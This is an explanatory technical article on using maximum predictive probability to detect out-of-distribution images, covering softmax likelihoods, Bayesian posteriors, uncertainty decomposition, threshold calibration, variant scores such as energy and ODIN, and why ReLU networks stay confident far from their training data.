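# Maximum predictive probability as an out-of-distribution detector: how it works, how AUC scores it on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and what approximate inference costs

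## Classifiers, likelihoods and posteriors: what the terms mean

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, the list has ten entries: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Given a photograph of a house number, this network must still return one of these ten labels, which will be wrong. The network also assigns the label a probability, and a low probability can serve as a warning that the label may be wrong.

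Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a driving system that should issue a warning and hand over control when it meets objects absent from its training. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes that a model should ideally signal "I don't know" when it cannot make a correct prediction. Most models in use have no such signal. A simple substitute is to flag every input whose most likely class has a probability below some threshold. The probability of that class is called the *maximum predictive probability*, and its behavior depends on how the classifier computes its probabilities.

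### From scores to probabilities

A classification network ends in a list of raw scores, one per class. These are the *logits*. Write $x$ for the input and $w$ for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The earlier layers condense the image into a vector of features $z(x)$, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant:

$$f_k(x;w) = w_k^{\top} z(x) + b_k$$

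A logit can be any real number. The *softmax* function turns the whole list into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p(y=k\mid x,w) = \frac{\exp f_k(x;w)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x;w)}$$

Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and truck, produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a picture. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the maximum predictive probability is 0.665. Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the top probability to 0.867. The three probabilities always sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

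Training needs a measure of error. The usual choice is the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

$$\ell(x,y;w) = -\log p(y\mid x,w)$$

Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.41 if the picture above shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over the training images is low.

Statisticians describe the same procedure in terms of *likelihood*. The likelihood of a setting of the weights is the probability that the network, with those weights, gives to all the labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$:

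$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) = \prod_n p(y_n\mid x_n,w)$$

Suppose the training set held only two pictures, and the network gave their correct labels probabilities of 0.665 and 0.9. The likelihood would be their product, 0.599. The two cross-entropy losses would add up to 0.513, which is the negative logarithm of 0.599, so minimizing cross-entropy is the same as maximizing this likelihood. It is usually called the softmax likelihood, or categorical likelihood. It is the probability of the labels given the images, and it does not estimate how common or strange the images are.

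### From one set of weights to many

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) point out in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the data seldom determine that setting uniquely. Many other settings fit the training examples about as well but can lead to different predictions on new inputs. A Bayesian method keeps all of these settings and counts each in proportion to its plausibility.

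The weighting starts from a *prior*, a distribution over weights that the modeler chooses before looking at the data. A common choice is a Gaussian centered on zero, which favors small weights:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(w;\,0,\alpha^2 I)$$

Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood to give the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)$$

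To classify a new input, the Bayesian averages the class probabilities over the posterior. The result is the *posterior predictive*:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

In practice, a computer calculates the sum on the right by drawing $M$ settings of the weights from the posterior, running the network with each, and averaging the probabilities.

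In a toy example, the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, with equal prior probability, and the training labels are three times as probable under A as under B. The posterior is then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. On a new picture, A gives cat, dog and truck the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while B gives them 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The posterior-weighted averages are 0.521, 0.245 and 0.234. Cat is still the most likely class, but the maximum predictive probability falls from 0.665 under A alone to 0.521, because B gives cat a much lower probability.

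The integral has no closed form for a real network with millions of weights. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method whose samples come from the true posterior in the limit of a long run. HMC can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data to produce one sample. Most researchers use approximations that need less computation, such as a Gaussian fitted around one solution or a *deep ensemble*, which averages the predicted probabilities of a handful of separately trained networks.

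### Inside and outside the training distribution

All of this assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same source as its training data, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Inputs from that source are *in-distribution*, and inputs from a different source are *out-of-distribution*.

The source can differ in two ways. In a covariate shift, the pictures change but the labels stay valid, as when a network trained on photographs of dogs receives a drawing of a dog. In a semantic shift, the pictures show classes that were not among the training labels. Yang and colleagues treat semantic shift as the main concern of OOD detection and require that the OOD data in a test share no labels with the training data. House numbers meet that rule for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but a drawing of a dog does not, and most users would want the network to classify the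 drawing correctly rather than reject it. A cautious user, in medical imaging for instance, may still want the system to reject anything that departs from the training source, even if its label is familiar.

An unusual input is also not necessarily out-of-distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier can be a rare example from the training distribution. For example, a photo of a frog taken from a strange angle is in-distribution if it came from the same source as the other frog photos.

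### Two reasons to be unsure

A classifier's probabilities can be spread out because the classes overlap or because the training data provide no information about the input. The first kind of uncertainty is called *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both kinds with a network that reads handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, which more training digits would not remove. A picture of a shirt should produce epistemic uncertainty, because the training data include nothing relevant to shirts.

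Softmax training can teach a network to be uncertain about the scrawl. If half of such scrawls are labelled 1 and half are labelled 7, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of one half. The training data contains no shirts, so nothing in the loss alone pushes the network to be less confident about the shirt. Averaging predictions over a posterior is meant to reduce that confidence. Weight settings that give similar predictions on the training data may give different predictions for the shirt, and averaging them makes the class probabilities more even.

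The usual way to measure the two parts uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. Li and colleagues give the standard split:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big] + I(y;w)$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the mutual information between label and weights, which measures how much the individual predictions disagree and counts as epistemic uncertainty. In the toy case with settings A and B, the total is 1.02, of which 0.83 is aleatoric and 0.19 epistemic.

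The maximum predictive probability does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two weight settings are equally plausible. For one picture, both settings give cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each. For another, one setting gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1. Averaging over the settings gives a maximum of 0.5 for both pictures, although the uncertainty is wholly aleatoric for the first and wholly epistemic for the second. A threshold on the maximum will therefore treat an ambiguous in-distribution picture and an unfamiliar one alike. It can also miss an unfamiliar picture. Li and colleagues describe a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs, the network may label it with high confidence. They distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty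 about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

No definition of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty is universally accepted, according to *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026). The boundary between the two depends on the model. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes, a coin toss looks like pure chance until someone measures the coin's motion. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring an extra feature of each input can reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) objects to the entropy formula itself, arguing that with a finite training set its two terms only estimate how much uncertainty more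 data would leave or remove, and that the estimates can be far off. *Position* (2026) reports that the two measured parts are often so strongly correlated as to be interchangeable. It also reports that in a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, the aleatoric part did better at OOD detection than the epistemic part, the reverse of what the textbook account suggests.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into four sources: chance variation between training runs, limited data, a family of models too narrow to contain the truth, and a shift between the training domain and the domain of use. Applying Bayes' rule to the weights of one network design addresses limited data. House numbers are a case of domain shift, so a posterior might fall short on them. Haußmann and colleagues say that whether an uncertainty estimate rises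 under such a shift depends on the method.

### Three quantities that go by the name "exact"

Papers on OOD detection use the word "exact" for at least three different things. In each case it means that a calculation follows a stated model without approximation, whether or not the model describes the world accurately.

*Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (Bui, 2024) uses "exact" to describe networks trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy. It compares them with alternatives that replace the softmax likelihood of the labels with a Gaussian one, which treats each logit as a noisy measurement of a fixed target.

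The exact posterior over weights is the distribution that Bayes' rule defines. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from it exactly only in the limit of an infinitely long run. Other approximations, such as a fitted Gaussian, need less computation.

*The density of the input.* A classifier models $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the label given the image. A generative model can learn $p(x)$, a density over images, which some designs compute exactly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, stress that a density must be integrated over a region to give a probability. They found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images. A density also depends on the coordinates. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution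 Detection*, show that stretching the axis can turn a high-density point into a low-density one, whereas it leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged. Their paper also illustrates how the terms can be confused, because its "Exact Likelihood" is a density score computed on the features of a CIFAR classifier and is unrelated to the softmax likelihood.

A detector that thresholds the maximum predictive probability never uses $p(x)$. The comparisons that bear on it are the ones that change the softmax likelihood or the posterior over weights, and these are separate choices. A network can learn with an exact likelihood and have no posterior at all. That is the normal situation: training finds one good setting $\hat{w}$, and prediction uses $p(y\mid x,\hat{w})$. Wilson and Izmailov describe this as a very crude approximate posterior, with all its probability piled on a single point. All four combinations occur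 in the literature:

| Likelihood | Treatment of the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | One setting | The "exact" CIFAR-10 networks of Bui |
| Softmax | Samples from the posterior | The HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues |
| Gaussian replacement | One setting | The other CIFAR-10 networks of Bui |
| Gaussian replacement | Posterior in closed form | Gaussian process classifiers, also in Bui |

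The last row shows that a model can be exact in one sense but not the other. A Gaussian process puts a distribution directly on functions, and with a Gaussian likelihood its posterior has an exact formula, so its inference is exact even though its likelihood is not. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, every network, "exact" or approximate, has a single setting of the weights, so a difference in detection between them is evidence about likelihoods, not about approximate posteriors.

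## How the detector works

The detector adds very little to an ordinary classifier. The network needs no retraining and no extra layers, and the only number to choose is a threshold, written $\tau$. For each input $x$, the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier and compute the class probabilities $p(y=k\mid x)$.
2. Take the largest one as the score, $s(x)=\max_k p(y=k\mid x)$.
3. Compare $s(x)$ with $\tau$.
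4. If $s(x)>\tau$, accept the input and return its most likely class. Otherwise, flag the input as out-of-distribution.

A picture whose most likely class has a probability of 0.665 would pass a threshold of 0.6, but the detector would flag it at a threshold of 0.7. What happens to a flagged input depends on the application. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) suggests handing it to a person or falling back on a simpler model.

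### Setting the threshold

Designers rarely know what unfamiliar inputs a system will receive, so they usually set the threshold using only in-distribution images that the network did not train on. They choose what share of ordinary inputs the system may flag by mistake, often 5%, and place $\tau$ so that this share of the held-out scores falls at or below it. With 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and a 5% share, $\tau$ would be the 50th lowest score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) describes setting thresholds from in-distribution validation samples, and *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) gives the same rule as a quantile of the scores on a calibration set.

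This procedure controls false alarms, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar images the detector will accept, because that depends on the images. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 48% of the house numbers. Researchers need OOD images to measure how many the detector wrongly accepts, but not to set the threshold.

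The 5% is also only an estimate, because another set of held-out images would give a slightly different threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) treats the problem as a statistical test. Each new input gets a *p-value*, roughly the share of ordinary images that look at least as strange. For the maximum predictive probability and $n$ calibration images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

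$$\hat u(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i : s(x_i)\le s(x)\}}{1+n}$$

Suppose 39 of 999 calibration images score no higher than the new input. The p-value is then 40/1000, or 0.04, and a detector with a 5% limit flags the input. The added ones in the formula correct for the finite size of the calibration set and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average over possible calibration sets. The rate for a particular set can still be higher than 5%. It typically lies within about 0.7 percentage points of 5% with 999 calibration images, and within about 2.2 points with 99.

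A designer who needs a stronger guarantee on the false-alarm rate can use a stricter cutoff on the p-value. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a search procedure for finding a cutoff that keeps this rate below 5% with, say, 90% probability. However, a stricter cutoff also flags fewer unfamiliar inputs.

### Averaging over several networks

When the prediction comes from a posterior or an ensemble, step 1 produces several lists of probabilities instead of one. The standard order is to average the lists first and take the maximum second:

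$$s(x)=\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y=k\mid x,w_m)$$

Suppose one network gives cat, dog and truck the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while another gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The averages are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, so the score is 0.495, and almost any sensible threshold would flag the picture as out-of-distribution. Averaging the two networks' maximums instead would give 0.98, which would not reflect the disagreement because the maximums leave out which class each network preferred.

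Averaging the networks' predictions and then taking the maximum never gives a higher score than averaging each network's maximum. The two scores are equal only when all the networks share a top class, so an ensemble lowers the score most where its members disagree about the label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the maximum of the averaged prediction as the confidence of a deep ensemble, and recommend five networks by default. Izmailov and colleagues apply the same score to their HMC samples. They suggest that nearly every sampled network may be overconfident while the average is not. For some CIFAR-10 test images, their sampler moves between networks that give the true label a probability near 1 and others that give it one near 0.

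Another option is to average the logits. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, call the maximum of the averaged probabilities the rule of thumb for ensembles, but they also propose using the largest averaged logit as the score. The two kinds of averaging can give very different results when confident networks disagree. For example, if one network produces the logits (10, 0, 0) for cat, dog and truck, and another produces (0, 4, 0), averaging their probabilities gives a maximum of 0.51. Averaging their logits gives (5, 2, 0), and applying the softmax to that gives a maximum of 0.95. The first network has larger logits, so it dominates the average and most of the disagreement disappears.

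Averaged logits can still be useful. Raina and Schmah trained networks on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 500 sets of weights from an approximate posterior. The largest averaged logit separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers somewhat better than the entropy of the averaged probabilities did. The two methods differ in both what they average and how they compute the score from that average, so the comparison cannot show which difference helped.

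### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They applied it to single networks, where the score is called *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). They used it to find both in-distribution inputs that the network had misclassified and inputs from another source, and presented it as a baseline.

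They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes), and MNIST (handwritten digits). The MNIST network was small, with three fully connected layers of 256 units. For both CIFAR datasets, they used a wide residual network, a much larger design for photographs, which mislabeled about 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 21% of the CIFAR-100 ones.

The OOD images for the two CIFAR networks were photographs from SUN, a collection covering 397 kinds of scene, and random noise. The MNIST network received letters and characters in several styles, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, and noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured detection mainly by the AUC, also written AUROC, which is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Some of their results, in percent, were:

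| Training data | OOD inputs | AUC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (letters in typefaces) | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |

In the last row, the MNIST network assigned pure noise a mean confidence of 91%, higher than the 86% it averaged on the digits it misread. Noise has no correct label, so 91% makes no sense as the probability that the label is right. The score still separated digits from noise with an AUC of 90.

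Detection depends on how the scores compare with one another, not on their absolute size. If a network gives most real digits a probability above 0.99, a threshold of 0.98 would catch noise images that score around 0.91. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that the softmax probability is misleading on its own but still useful for telling in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks both gave Gaussian noise a mean confidence of 77%, but the AUC was 97 for the CIFAR-10 network and 88 for the CIFAR-100 network. A likely reason is that the CIFAR-100 network, which had a higher error rate, was also less confident about its own test images. A threshold chosen for one network therefore can't be reused for another, because a score of 0.8 may be low for one classifier and typical for the next.

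The baseline also worked on text and speech, though not in every test. With a classifier that judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative, it distinguished those reviews from product reviews with an AUC of 95. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUC was 80 for tweets but only 61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. For speech recognition, Hendrycks and Gimpel had to leave out the "blank" symbol, which their network predicted with high confidence at most time steps. The AUC was then at least 98 for speech mixed with background noise and 85 for Chinese speech.

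On the other task, finding misclassified test images, the AUC was 97 for MNIST, 93 for CIFAR-10 and 87 for CIFAR-100. In the same paper, adding a component that learned to reconstruct the input and to recognize artificially distorted examples improved on the baseline, raising the average AUC for MNIST from 93 to 100.

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not run two tests that later became standard, which use CIFAR-100 or SVHN as OOD data for a CIFAR-10 network. They used CIFAR-100 as a training set and did not use SVHN at all, so their score of 95 for CIFAR-10 against SUN scenes is not a reference value for either test. In the same year, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran the SVHN test in reverse, training on house numbers and testing on CIFAR-10 photographs.

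### Close variants

Several later detectors keep the classifier and the threshold but compute a different score from the same logits. These scores often agree with the maximum probability, but they can disagree on a pair of pictures like the following. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the network gives the first picture the logits (10, 8, 0) and the second (5, 0, 0). The first picture's logits indicate strong evidence for a cat and nearly as much for a dog, while the second's indicate less evidence, all of it for a cat. The maximum probability is 0.88 for the first picture and 0.99 for the second, so the maximum-probability detector rates the first as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

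**Entropy.** The entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, depends on all of them rather than only the largest. The detector flags an input when the entropy is high. Entropy and maximum probability always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are three or more. For example, (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) has a higher maximum than (0.60, 0.40, 0), but also a higher entropy, because the remainder is spread over two classes. The difference is often small in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score that measures how far the probabilities are from an even split, which is equivalent to entropy, and found that its results closely tracked those of the maximum probability.

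**Maximum logit.** This score skips the softmax and takes the largest raw value:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x)=\max_k f_k(x)$$

A low maximum logit flags a picture as out-of-distribution. This score reverses the order of the two pictures, since the first has a maximum logit of 10 and the second has 5. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) argue for this score when a classifier has hundreds or thousands of classes. Many of those classes look alike, so the classifier may divide its probability for an ordinary photograph among several of them. The maximum probability then falls because the exact class is hard to determine, even though the picture is familiar.

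They tested the idea on classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labeled photographs, using plant and animal species absent from it as OOD data. For a residual network, the mean AUC rose from 54.6 with the maximum probability to 63.2 with the maximum logit. Both scores are poor, and the first is barely better than guessing. This dilution is less of a problem on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, although its cats and dogs can cause it on a small scale.

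**Energy.** Liu and colleagues proposed a score that combines all the logits:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_k \exp\!\big(f_k(x)/T\big)$$

Here $T$ is a *temperature*, a positive number that divides the logits, and Liu and colleagues recommend simply setting it to 1. The detector flags inputs with high energy, or equivalently a low value of $-E(x)$. At $T=1$, the negative energy is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. It is usually close to the largest logit, and for the two pictures it comes to 10.13 and 5.01. Its relation to the maximum probability is exact:

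$$\log\max_k p(y=k\mid x)=E(x)+\max_k f_k(x)$$

On familiar images the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. Liu and colleagues see this as the weakness of the maximum probability. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number received almost identical maximum probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

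The energy and the maximum logit both depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. Adding 5 to every logit raises the maximum logit by 5 and lowers the energy by 5, but it doesn't change the probabilities or the cross-entropy loss. The loss therefore does not directly determine the overall level. Experiments give mixed results on whether that level helps to detect unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images and found that, across six OOD collections, the average share of OOD images accepted was 51% with the maximum probability and 33% with the energy. On SVHN, the energy lowered the share from 48% to 36%, but the AUC, which covers all thresholds, was slightly better for the maximum probability, at 91.9 against 91.0.

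Energy also works with ensembles. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), averaging the members' energies gave better detection than every other score compared, including the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

**ODIN.** Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the maximum probability but changed what goes into it. Their detector, ODIN, first divides the logits by a temperature:

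$$S(x;T)=\max_k\frac{\exp(f_k(x)/T)}{\sum_j\exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

They used $T=1000$, which makes the probabilities nearly equal. For three classes, every maximum then lies just above one third, but the tiny differences still put the inputs in order. Liang and colleagues show that at a very high temperature this order depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. With $K$ classes and $\hat y$ the most likely one, that gap is

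$$U_1(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\ne\hat y}\big[f_{\hat y}(x)-f_i(x)\big]$$

The logits (10, 8, 0) have gaps of 2 and 10, which average 6. For (5, 0, 0), both gaps are 5. Raising the temperature is therefore enough to reverse the ranking of the two pictures, without changing the network.

The second part of ODIN alters the image itself. It shifts every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the top probability:

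$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\big)$$

The detector then runs the altered image through the network and compares the score $S(\tilde x;T)$ with a threshold. The shift raises the score of almost any image, but Liang and colleagues found that it tends to raise the scores of in-distribution images more, because the network's output is more sensitive to small changes in them. With one CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of cropped TinyImageNet photographs accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

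Unlike the basic detector, ODIN needs a backward pass through the network to find the direction of the shift, and then a second forward pass. Liang and colleagues also chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using a separate collection of OOD images, whereas the basic detector can be set up without any. They report similar results when tuning on other collections, including pure noise. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues nevertheless left ODIN out of their comparison because they wanted detectors that had not been tuned on any anomalies.

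The table below gives each score for the two pictures. A higher value counts as more familiar for every score except entropy, where a lower value does.

| Score | Logits (10, 8, 0) | Logits (5, 0, 0) | More familiar picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.881 | 0.987 | Second |
| Entropy | 0.366 | 0.080 | Second |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 | First |
| Negative energy, $T=1$ | 10.13 | 5.01 | First |
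| Maximum probability, $T=1000$ | 0.33467 | 0.33445 | First |

Which order is better depends on what the detector is for. If the first picture is a CIFAR-10 dog that looks like a cat, the maximum logit and the energy correctly score it as in-distribution. A user who wants to avoid wrong labels might still prefer to flag it, since the network splits its probability between dog and cat. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, describes this trade-off as common. Many detectors that beat the maximum probability on OOD inputs are worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions on in-distribution inputs.

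The maximum probability remains a standard baseline. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares against it, along with ODIN, energy and the maximum logit. Bui uses it to compare likelihoods, and Izmailov and colleagues use it to compare HMC with deep ensembles. The energy and the maximum logit can rank two inputs in the opposite order from the maximum probability, so a gain or loss measured with the maximum probability may not hold for the other two scores, even on the same networks.

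## Why confidence falls on unfamiliar images, and when it does not

The detector works only if the network is less confident about unfamiliar images, yet the cross-entropy loss does not reward this. Pearce and colleagues surveyed published results and found AUCs between about 75 and 99, where guessing would score 50. These results contradict the conclusion of many researchers that softmax confidence cannot show whether an input is unfamiliar. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improved on softmax confidence by only 1 to 5 points.

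### Confidence far from the training data

A theorem gives one reason to distrust a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that as almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1.

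The proof has three steps. First, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, each of them convex. Second, as $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, so the point must eventually enter a last region and stay there. Third, inside that region each logit has the form $\alpha\,v_k^{\top}x + a_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $v_k^{\top}x$. Its probability is

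$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k^*}\exp\!\big(\alpha\,(v_j-v_{k^*})^{\top}x+a_j-a_{k^*}\big)}$$

Every slope difference in the sum is negative, so the exponentials shrink to zero as $\alpha$ grows. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck in the last region are $0.3\alpha$, $0.2\alpha$ and $0.1\alpha+1$. At $\alpha=10$ they are 3, 2 and 2, and the probability of cat is 0.58. At $\alpha=100$ they are 30, 20 and 11, and the probability of cat is 0.99995.

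The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slope vectors in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. A fixed temperature does not prevent the overconfidence, because it only slows the growth of the logits. The softmax is not the only cause. In a radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, the same softmax gives nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

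Pearce and colleagues reply that images cannot grow without limit, as the proof requires, because pixel values have a fixed range. They also question whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as out-of-distribution. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, but they tested whether scaling up an image could still produce high confidence. They scaled up images of random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images, so a limited pixel range does not guarantee low confidence. Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it leaves about 88% of the pixel values at their maximum, so these were very bright, speckled images unlike photographs.

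Confidence did fall on less contrived images. The same network's mean confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on house numbers, 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.83 on smoothed noise. But an adversary could easily reverse the drop on noise. When Hein and colleagues changed each pixel value of the noise by up to 0.3, choosing the changes to raise confidence, the mean rose to 1.00 and the AUC fell to 3.5, which means the detector ranked nearly every noise image as more familiar than the real photographs.

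A network can also be trained directly to have low confidence on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, altered to make the network as confident as possible, and added a penalty for confidence on them. Mean confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 0.76, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the smaller fall it produces, from 0.95 to 0.80, needs another explanation. Pearce and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one in the last layer and one in the layers before it.

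### Evenly spread class directions

Leaving out the constant, the logit that the last layer computes from a class's weight vector $w_k$ and the image's feature vector $z$ is

$$w_k^{\top}z=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. An image gets a high probability for a class if its feature vector is long and points in that class's direction. It gets a low maximum probability if its feature vector lies near a boundary between classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector catches an unfamiliar image only if it lands, roughly speaking, closer to a boundary than 95% of the familiar ones do.

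Pearce and colleagues asked which arrangement of class directions gives the lowest cross-entropy loss, with a penalty on large weights. They assumed that the features of each class form a Gaussian cluster, that all clusters lie equally far from the origin, and that the feature space has at least $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ classes. The best arrangement then has weight vectors of equal length, no constants, and a tight cluster of features around each class direction. The directions are as far apart as possible, with the same angle between every pair:

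$$\cos\theta_{ij}=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For three classes the angle is 120 degrees, and for ten it is just over 96. The trained networks that Pearce and colleagues examined came fairly close to this pattern. The main exception was networks with many classes, where related classes such as dog breeds shared features and lay closer together.

An even arrangement of the class weight vectors helps detection because turning a feature vector away from its class direction then lowers the maximum probability. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two and three classes, and approximately for large numbers of classes. When the arrangement is uneven, turning the vector away can raise the maximum instead. Suppose three classes have the two-dimensional weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which leaves the lower half of the plane empty. A feature vector of (1, 0) points exactly along the third class's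 weight vector and gets a maximum probability of 0.665. Turning it 26 degrees into the empty half, to (0.9, −0.44), raises the maximum to 0.700, because the vector moves away from the first class as well as the third.

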